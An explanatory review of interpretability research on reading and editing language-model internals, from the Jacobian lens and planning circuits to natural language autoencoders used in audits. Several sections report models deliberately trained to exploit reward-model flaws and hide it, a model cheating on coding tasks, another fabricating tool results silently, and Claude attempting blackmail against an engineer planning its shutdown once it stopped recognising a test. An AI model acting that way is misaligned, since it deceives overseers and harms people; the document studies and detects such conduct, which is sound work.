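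Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the numbers. The two swaps should have worked at the same depth if the spider direction contained a little of "8" and the ant direction a little of "6", so that swapping the animals changed the answer directly. The review finds this argument convincing, although in a reproduction on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, the two kinds of swap worked about equally well on some prompts. It also finds the arithmetic results compelling. While Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its readouts reached 21, then 42, then 49, in successively later layers.

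The fourth property is that many different processes can use the same content. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". This is good evidence that the processes for looking up these facts all use the same representation of the country. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with numbers. It failed most often for concepts that were only weakly present in the readout before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that the lens doesn't find.

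The fifth property is selectivity. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

Some information also enters the J-space only when a task requires it to be there. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to track how many characters it has written in the current line. No such numbers appeared in the readouts while the model did this, but they did when the researchers asked how long the line was. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties then changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

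### What a model can do without it

These swaps changed one concept at a time. Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space much more broadly, by removing the ten most active directions at every token across a range of layers. They spared words the model was about to output, so that the removal would damage its reasoning and not its output.

Sonnet 4.5 could still judge whether a review was positive, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions that required an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero. It also became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets. The split between affected and unaffected abilities isn't exact, since *J-Space* points out that stronger suppression can also make the model less coherent.

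The most useful result for monitoring models came from mathematics problems, where suppressing the J-space did much less harm when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. The written steps apparently replaced some of what the model would otherwise have kept in the J-space. If so, a model that stops writing down its reasoning should rely more on the J-space, and the lens could recover some of what its chain of thought no longer contains.

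### How far the brain comparison goes

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the modern version of the workspace theory, exchanged several rounds of comments with the Anthropic team before publication. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they are impressed that a similar organisation emerged from training without anyone building it in. They suggest it may be a general solution for any system that has to chain reasoning steps and reuse intermediate results.

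They also point out differences between the J-space and the brain's workspace. The brain's workspace probably relies on particular neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space shares its neurons with everything else the model does. The brain also has loops that can sustain a thought, but a transformer can chain only as many silent steps as its layers allow before it has to output text.

Another difference was that information enters the brain's workspace abruptly, in an all-or-nothing way called ignition, while at first there was no evidence of this in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues then tested for it by blending the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as one about a place someone's sister wants to visit. In early layers the activation varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend, but from about layer 38 it jumped to one country or the other. They measured this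 jump without using the lens, which is good evidence that the workspace layers are more than a product of the lens.

Dehaene and Naccache proposed further tests based on experiments on people. In one, the model read a sentence that implied France without naming it, then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the France direction from the early workspace layers barely affected its ability to name France. But when it was supposed to name a different country, it answered "France" about five times as often as before. It apparently needed the concept in its J-space to avoid saying it. In another test, the first word of a sequence determined the last, so that "violin" at the start meant "river" at the end. Preliminary results suggest that the model needs its J-space to connect the two words when others come between them, but not when the two are next to each other.

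### A common internal format

Ruthenis predicted that the parts of a capable network would exchange information in a stable format that people could learn to read. The J-space is the best evidence so far that something like this happens. A feed-forward layer amplifies J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, but gives no such advantage to the directions that individual neurons write. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the research, adds that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones.

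A small group of attention heads, the units that copy information between tokens, seems to specialise in moving J-space content. The researchers tested this by adding the direction for a word such as "lightning" while the model read a question about whether anyone had put a thought into its activations. The model named the right word 54% of the time. Switching off these heads reduced this to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads did not lower it.

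The review gives much the same reason as Ruthenis for expecting a shared format. When a model reads the name Michael Jordan, it retrieves basketball, Chicago and many other facts before determining which of them it will need, so it helps if the same direction always represents a given concept. The argument doesn't apply to information that one process produces and only one other uses, because those two could use a format that the rest of the model doesn't.

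The evidence therefore supports part of what Ruthenis predicted. There appears to be a common format for information that any part of the model might need, and one matrix per layer is enough to read a good deal of it. However, Gurnee and colleagues didn't show that the network has the distinct modules Ruthenis assumed. They also recovered something closer to a vocabulary than a language, so a readout of "dog", "man" and "bite" wouldn't reveal who bit whom. They suspect the model organises these concepts in ways a list can't show. Reading a plan, or writing in a goal such as "do what the user intends", would require knowing how the concepts fit together.

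### Improving the lens

Some of the lens's blind spots are correctable faults of the method. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the early layers contained nothing that a model could put into words or whether the lens was failing to read what was there. *R-lens* shows that the lens was at least partly at fault. Errors build up when effects are calculated backwards through many layers, so the new lens treats some of the non-linear steps as constants in that calculation. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, it found "Japan" at layer 2, while the original didn't find it until layer 14. In nearly all the models tested, removing the directions that the new lens identified also damaged the answers more than removing those identified by the original. The new lens's advantage was greatest in the largest model and absent in the smallest ones.

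Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates* as an early result. The original lens gives every token position equal weight, even though some positions contribute mostly noise. To correct this, the J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and learns how to weight them, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad clusters. It also includes the R-lens correction and filters out recurring irrelevant words. It still uses a single matrix for each layer, so it is just as easy to use, and it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

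The method may not work on every model. *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2, a small, old model, where the logit lens did better. One measure was how highly each lens ranked the correct answer. The Jacobian lens should be expected to lose on that measure, since it isn't meant to predict the output, but it also lost on a task it should win according to the theory. The replication used only 30 texts and then 150, though Gurnee and colleagues had needed just 10 to beat the logit lens on Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders have had more success with newer models. *J-Space* reproduced the spider readout on Google's Gemma 3 4B, but not the swap.

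### Thoughts without words

The lens can name only concepts that are single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so it shows up as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around this by finding a direction for each of about 12,700 common words. They had Claude write passages that led up to each word, then used the average activation at the end of those passages to find the word's direction. With these directions they could swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change the composer's nationality from Russian to German, which they couldn't do using the first tokens of the two names. They also trained a model to describe activations in short phrases, but on average the phrases accounted for only 31% of the variance in a standardised version of the activations.

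All these methods produce only words, as do the interpreters that turn activations into plain English, so they are poorly suited to testing Yudkowsky's claim that an AI's most important concepts will be alien. A concept with no name would appear only as loosely related words, if at all. The researchers sometimes get readouts they can't make sense of, and they don't know whether these are noise or real content they fail to recognise.

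Most of a model's activity also lies outside the J-space. When the researchers examined this activity with sparse autoencoders, much of it looked like bookkeeping, such as a feature for the first digit of a page range in a citation. But the count of characters in a line was also outside the J-space, and it controlled what the model wrote. A bad habit that training had reinforced often enough might also control the model's output from outside the J-space, so the researchers recommend the lens as only one of several tools for auditing models. The lens is better suited to reasoning that a model has to work out afresh. The researchers have even influenced such reasoning by training a model on what it would say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. A deception that a model had to invent step by step would probably leave traces in the J-space, but it might leave none if the model had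 practised it thousands of times.

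## Whether trained networks contain plans and goals that can be changed

The Jacobian lens can show that a model is thinking about a spider, but not what the model is trying to achieve. To retarget a system, people would have to find a goal inside it that they could change. Researchers have looked for plans and goals in networks that solve mazes, play chess, push boxes and write verse. There is also a theorem about world models, which every planner needs.

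### What a capable agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent good enough at reaching many different multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its world. The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, and that the probability of each result of an action stays the same over time. Each goal given to the agent can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, it does at least 90% as well as a perfect agent.

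A world model here means a set of estimates of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The researchers recover these estimates by offering the agent choices. Suppose someone wants to know how often a robot's push opens a stiff door. The robot will push ten times, and must commit beforehand to the door opening either at most k times or more than k times. If a push works 70% of the time, the chance of more than 6 successes is about 65%, so a good agent chooses "more than 6" when k is 6. The chance of more than 7 is only about 38%, so it chooses "at most 7" when k is 7. The switch between these two values of k shows that a push works about 70% of the time.

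Longer sequences give more accurate estimates. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 for sequences of 51 subgoals and 0.0105 for sequences of 5,001. An agent that fails fairly often must therefore still have an accurate model of its world if it can handle long enough goals, though the model may be poor for very rare events. Agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action need no world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour on such goals reveals nothing about the probabilities.

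Real agents will often break the assumption that they are competent at every goal. The researchers tested this with an agent in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. Although the agent failed completely at some goals, the researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, and this error fell as the agent got better at long goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their world, and shows that less general agents already contain enough information.

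This supports Ruthenis's expectation that a capable system will contain a world model, but not the expectation that people will be able to read it. The method recovers the model from the agent's choices alone, without looking at its activations. For example, the table of 625 moves on the five-by-five grid contains no map, but its entry for getting from row 3, column 4 to the square above is "up". Someone who knew that every move has a fixed result could work out from such entries where each move leads. Richens and colleagues also say that they have proved only that the information exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

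We can learn even less about goals from the theorem, because the agent receives its goal from outside. If the goal is unknown, people can try to infer it from behaviour, but they need to know how the world works and how the agent behaves in several different environments. The agent in the red-door maze shows why one environment may not be enough.

### Moving the cheese in a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for a goal inside a network that other researchers had trained to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. The network has 3.5 million weights. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

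The group examined about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the network had to choose between the two. Three distances predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after the group controlled for walking distance. The network therefore seems to have at least two goals, one of which is activated by nearby cheese. Shard theory would predict much the same, and Alex Turner, who helped develop that theory, was in the group.

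About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds to the maze. The researchers found 11 channels that were most active where the cheese was. They copied the activations in these channels from one maze to another. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

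In one edit, the researchers changed only one of 32,768 activations, raising a single point in one of these channels to 5.5. The network then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured success as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the right move at each step of the direct route to the chosen square. Across all the squares of small mazes, this averaged 0.647 for the edit to one channel and 0.695 for an edit to all 11. At 0.647 per step, the chance of ten right moves in a row is only about 1.3%, although a network that takes a wrong step can turn back.

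Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the group didn't find. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, apparently because the network still tended to head for that corner.

Of these experiments, this one is most like the edit on the grid, where (1, 1) became (5, 5). But it may have changed a belief rather than a goal, since the edited network behaves as if the cheese were somewhere else. Making it seek something other than cheese would require changing whatever makes it approach cheese. The experiment also doesn't show whether the network plans a route or just has a habit of moving towards cheese.

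### A chess network that looks ahead

Chess is a better place to look for planning. The engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, which processes a position once and proposes a move. The paper uses about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't, since these were the most likely to require thinking ahead. In a typical puzzle, the player gives up a piece, the opponent takes it, and the player then has a winning move. The paper tests whether the network represents that later move while it is choosing the first one.

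The researchers made a small change to each position that altered the strong network's choice but barely affected the weak one's. They copied the resulting activations, one square at a time, into the strong network while it processed the original position. In layer 10, copying the activations for the square where the later move would land reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, which is enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the one that differed between the two positions and the one where the first move landed, the largest effect averaged 0.55, which would lower 50% to only 37%.

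They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Setting a single attention weight in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the player's later move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead, but not yet that it searches, which involves comparing several possible lines of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports that the network considers more than one line and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks varies greatly with the position.

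However, looking ahead doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used a version of the logit lens to see which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first in some middle layer but not in the final output. Tests like those of Jenner and colleagues showed that look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the final layers overrode it.

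In 87% of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network played a quiet move instead. Its late layers increasingly favour safe play, which is sensible in most positions. A second output, which estimates who will win, gave a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the network's chosen move in 97% of the puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

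This result complicates retargeting, because the network contains something like a planner but a habit can override it. Even if someone had given the look-ahead part a new goal, the final layers could still have replaced its choice with a safe move in positions like these. This is closer to what Shah expects, with planning as one influence among several. Still, people could find the habit and work against it. These studies looked for future moves, not a stored goal, so they don't show whether the aim of winning is stored separately in the network.

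### Plans for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player on a small grid pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without being given a world model or a search procedure. The network runs its three layers three times before each move, so it has the kind of loop that Vendrov thought a planner would need.

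The researchers trained two kinds of probes on the activations for each square. One predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and the other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes changed as the network ran. It would start with an obvious route, then replace it with a longer one after apparently detecting that the first was blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, its plans improved.

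To check that the agent followed these plans, they built 200 levels in which it could reach the boxes by a short or a long route. At every step, they added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent took it. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Similar edits to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random vectors of similar size worked in 4% to 34%.

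Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of how another network of the same design makes its plans. They found that 59 of its 96 channels hold the plan directly, so they didn't need probes. If a channel for "right" is active at a square, a box or the agent will move right from there. Erasing what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous moment lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Edits to the path channels produced the intended move in 88% of cases.

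The network builds a plan from both ends. Some of its connections start short stretches of route at the boxes and at the targets, and others extend each stretch one square at a time. When a stretch runs into a wall, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so a different route can develop. The connections that extend a route represent where each move leads, so they are part of a world model that people can read. The researchers used this knowledge to predict the effect of a change. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but when they strengthened the extending connections by a factor of 1.4, it could solve a 40-by-40 level.

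This is a real planner, and people can read and change its plans. But the edits by Bush and colleagues changed only the route, and the agent still put every box on a target. Some channels represent where the targets are, so an editor might be able to move a target as the maze group moved the cheese. The aim of getting boxes onto targets seems to be part of the connections, since they start routes at targets. If so, the network has a single built-in goal and no variable where someone could write another, like the design in which Shah saw no reason for a planner to stay general.

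### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models take on a new task with every prompt, so they might keep their goals in a more replaceable form. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. They approximated its feed-forward layers with 30 million features that were easier to interpret, and traced how these features influenced each other and the output. They then checked their findings by changing activity inside the original model.

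In one test, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Its second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", through features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead.

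The researchers also put the features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. One poem began "There once was a bot named Claude", and the model's original second line was "Whose responses were never flawed". With "green" added, the model wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", which built a sensible line around the new word but no longer rhymed. So the edit replaced a subgoal, and the model pursued the new one even though it didn't serve the larger goal of writing a rhyme.

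Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their method might have missed plans in the rest, or the model might sometimes write without planning. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from that quarter.

Two papers from 2026 are stricter about what counts as a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* argues that most researchers have looked for signs of a goal, such as a word the model will write later, but not for the reasoning that leads to it. Its definition also requires the model to work backwards from the later word to a context in which that word fits, and researchers must show this by intervening on the model. It credits the work on rhymes with providing such evidence, unlike most earlier work. *Where's the Plan?* similarly distinguishes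 places where a probe can detect information about later text from places where changing that information changes the text.

Probes find some information about longer plans. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used them to predict the upcoming actions of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The best probe predicted the next action 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted five actions in a row correctly 7.3% of the time and seven in a row 3.8% of the time. Random guessing would get five in a row about 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because an agent that often repeats its last action is easier to predict than one that acts at random.

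The probes predicted the next action best from activations recorded after the model had written out its reasoning, but predicted sequences of five or more actions best from activations recorded beforehand. The activations may therefore represent a rough plan at first and then mainly the next action. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also describes a gap between the systematic planning that training should produce and the short-range planning that researchers mostly observe. Models that write out their reasoning may still make long plans, since the text can hold the plan, but people can already redirect such plans with a new prompt.

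### Changing how a model behaves

Steering can change what a model talks about, not just its rhymes. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an early demonstration in which turning up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge. The company then tested whether similar edits could reduce social biases.

Researchers have usually had to train something, or at least collect examples of the behaviour they wanted, before they could steer a model. Shone and Dunlap did neither in the second part of their work on neurons. They, or an AI agent working for them, chose neurons by looking at the texts that made each one fire and the words it contributed to the output. They then steered open models with the fixed vector that each chosen neuron adds, which changed behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

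They also compared the neurons of models before and after further training that gave the models unwanted behaviours, such as a backdoor (a hidden response to a particular trigger). This helped an auditor find the behaviours. The further training had mostly reused functions that neurons already had, which fits the proposal of Marks and colleagues that later training selects from what a model learned while predicting text.

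Anthropic's researchers have also tried to change a model's conduct by changing what it thinks about. If a model reasons with concepts it might put into words, training it to say different things in one situation could alter its silent reasoning in another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a method based on this idea, called counterfactual reflection training. The researchers trained the model to state ethical principles that applied to a task if it were interrupted during the task and asked to reflect. They didn't train it on how to do the task itself.

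*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the model then behaved better in the same tasks when nobody interrupted it. Words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the Jacobian lens's readouts. When the researchers removed these representations from the activations, most of the improvement disappeared. This is good evidence that the training worked through the model's unspoken thoughts and didn't just add a new habit. The better conduct therefore depends on those thoughts coming up, and they might not in a situation quite unlike the ones in training.

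A change in behaviour can also mislead researchers about what has changed inside a model. Developers sometimes use a method called unlearning to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to hack, by training it until it does badly on questions about the subject. But a model may get the same low score whether it has lost the knowledge or still has it and can't or won't use it. Shone and Dunlap examined models after several kinds of cybersecurity unlearning and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They compare the mechanism to a backdoor.

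One possible reason is that a model can recall a fact by several paths, as Shone and Dunlap found in the first part of their work. It may be easier for training to add a mechanism that detects the dangerous subject and blocks the answer than to alter all those paths.

### How a new goal would differ from new behaviour

If an editor could change a system's goal instead of its individual moves, an occasional wrong move would matter much less, because the system could correct it. When each move has to be changed separately and each change works 88% of the time, as with the edits to the path channels in Sokoban, the chance that 20 moves in a row all come out as intended is 0.88^20, or about 8%. By contrast, when someone knocks the planner on the five-by-five grid off its route, it recalculates the distances from its new square and continues to the goal.

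The same ability could let a system that still had its old goal find a new way to reach it after each change to its behaviour. Bush and colleagues kept applying part of their edit at every step, so their results don't show how long a plan would have stayed changed if they had stopped. That hardly matters for a route in a box-pushing game, but a developer trying to retarget a powerful AI system could not count on blocking every way to reach the old goal.

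A good test of retargeting would therefore put obstacles in the system's way after the edit. If the system found new ways to reach the new goal and didn't use new chances to reach the old one, the edit would have replaced the goal. The maze network passes part of this test because it found its own way to many of the chosen squares, but it still tended to head for the corner. The edits to language models changed a word, a topic or a tendency, but the experiments didn't test whether any of them gave the model a lasting goal that it would find new ways to pursue.

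Training a bad goal out of a system could fail in the same way as unlearning. The system might learn to recognise the situations in which developers penalise the goal, and stop pursuing it only there. In those situations, it would behave as if the goal were gone.

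## Whether reading the internals exposes hidden motives

A system that hides a bad goal can pass the same behavioural tests as one that no longer has it. Researchers hope their internals differ, and Anthropic now looks for signs of hidden motives in a model's activations before releasing it.

### Turning activations into sentences

One of the tools Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6 was the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study, a describer and a rebuilder. Training repeats four steps:

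1. The original model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token, often from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The describer receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. The rebuilder, which never receives h, reads the description and produces an estimate of the activation, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the rebuilder to bring ĥ closer to h, and rewards the describer for descriptions that lead to a close match.

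Nobody knows what the correct description of an activation is, so the match takes the place of an answer key. The researchers report it as

fraction explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect rebuilding would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

An untrained describer produces nonsense because its input has never included an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. The summaries gave the descriptions their readable style, but may also have introduced some of Opus 4.5's assumptions about how models think.

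### What the audit of Opus 4.6 found

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. One replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian before the vodka came up, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. It had apparently fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

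Another case was closer to a hidden motive. The researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces how features influence the output, supported the finding that the model had worked out the answer in advance.

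The researchers also used the descriptions to change the model's behaviour. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions did. The researchers then edited the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty, had the rebuilder turn both versions into activations, and steered the model along the difference between the two, after which it gave odd numbers much more often. The descriptions had therefore picked up something that affected the choice, although the model's behaviour in this test also depended on small details of the prompt.

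### Finding a motive that researchers planted

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how well the method exposes motives on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had deliberately been given one. Its training data included a fictional Oxford study of 52 flaws supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent then questioned the model and examined its internals. The agent succeeded if it found the common cause of the odd behaviour, which was that the model was knowingly exploiting flaws in reward models.

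Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent won 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder but no access to the training data. Without the autoencoder, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

This is an improvement, but most audits still failed. The describer also started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had learned about the fictional study and might have added some of that knowledge to its descriptions. When agents could search the early training data, they often found the study almost at once, and the autoencoder did not help.

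### How a description can be wrong

Descriptions often contain false details. One for a poem about a carrot included "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and that claims recurring at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But they could check only claims about the text, and there is nothing to check a description against when it claims that the model is worried about a grader.

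*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) traces the problem to the training objective. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. For example, if the describer happens to mention a white jacket whenever the text is amateur verse, the rebuilder can learn that a jacket means amateur verse. The false detail then helps it rebuild the activation more accurately.

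Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The rebuilder did nearly as well with the altered descriptions, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. This is reassuring about hidden codes, but a detail like the jacket would also survive translation.

A description of an activation can also be true for the wrong reason. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes whether a claim about an activation is true from whether the describer based that claim on the activation. For example, a describer could work out from an activation that the text was about blackmail, then correctly guess that the model suspected a test, without finding any sign of suspicion in the activation.

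Some experiments show that describers do more than reconstruct the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied them to models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The descriptions included the word at 14% to 27% of positions, even though the describers had not been retrained for these models. However, a describer might sometimes have guessed the word from the hints.

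In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions of a model's activations contain knowledge that the model doesn't report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify a writer's native language or age group, or the period of a book. It usually did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. They also gave it office tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up a result without saying so. Some descriptions of its activations while it did this included phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that it was representing the result as invented.

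More training doesn't reliably make descriptions more useful. All of Bazzani and Mossing's measures improved at first, but the descriptions later became worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind an unspoken calculation, while the rebuilding score kept rising. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones briefly at the end of training made descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague. Lek, Xia and colleagues instead changed the objective so that a description had to fit the whole range of activations compatible with it (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). This limited the growth of false claims in three model families.

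### Whether a model knows it is in a test

If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Models sometimes say in their reasoning that they suspect a test, but Opus 4.6 also appears to suspect one without saying so. In one test, it had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it. It declined without mentioning a test, but a description of one of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

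To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Anthropic reports signs of awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although the model never voiced suspicion in that test. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and under 1% for real conversations.

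Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was higher in tests than in real use, and it tended to fall when they rewrote test questions to look more like real requests. It also rose when they steered the model towards representing a test and fell when they steered it away. The steering result best addresses the worry about guessing, because the researchers changed the activations directly.

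The percentages are still only useful for comparisons. In the blackmail test, the descriptions revealed awareness less often than the model's own words did, because the 50 tokens usually missed the short passage expressing suspicion. Even descriptions of tokens next to that passage didn't mention the suspicion.

The Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say, gave similar evidence about Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a version of the blackmail test in which the model reads about an executive's affair and then about the executive's plan to shut it down. The readouts included "leverage" during the first part and "survival" during the second, before the model had written anything. They also included "fake" and "fictional".

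The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 words and word fragments of this kind. The share of runs in which the model called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13, or about 7%. In most runs the model still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail was wrong whatever its situation.

This shows how misleading a clean result can be. If the runs were independent, 0 attempts in 180 would be strong evidence that the true rate was below about 1.7%:

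0.983¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.05

The rate was about four times that limit once the model no longer recognised the test. Removing so many related words may have disturbed its judgement in other ways, as Nanda and colleagues warned about steering. But the model's written reasoning in those runs described the shutdown as a real threat, which the researchers expected if the removal had worked.

### Readings from models trained to misbehave

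Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to two models with known faults, one of which had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its developers trained it on documents about ways to cheat, then rewarded it in environments where cheating worked, and finally gave it safety training that fixed its behaviour in conversation but not in longer coding tasks.

The researchers gave this model 40 ordinary coding requests. When it began its answer with "I", the readouts contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", even when the user only asked for a program to check credit card numbers. The readouts from a comparison model without the special training contained almost none of these words.

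The words already appeared after the model had read the documents, before it had learned to cheat for rewards. Rewarding the model made them more common, and safety training made them somewhat less common. So the lens may have partly picked up the model's knowledge of cheating, not only an intention to cheat. The lens found nothing on requests unrelated to coding.

The other model, like the one in the auditing game, had a motive to exploit the supposed flaws of reward models. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the readouts at the start of its answers, even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23. They never appeared in the readouts of a comparison model. The older logit lens found neither word in the model with this motive.

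The results are impressive, but the researchers knew what they were looking for. An auditor who didn't would see "reward" and "bias" listed alongside "assistant", "chat" and "prompt", and would have to recognise that the first two mattered.

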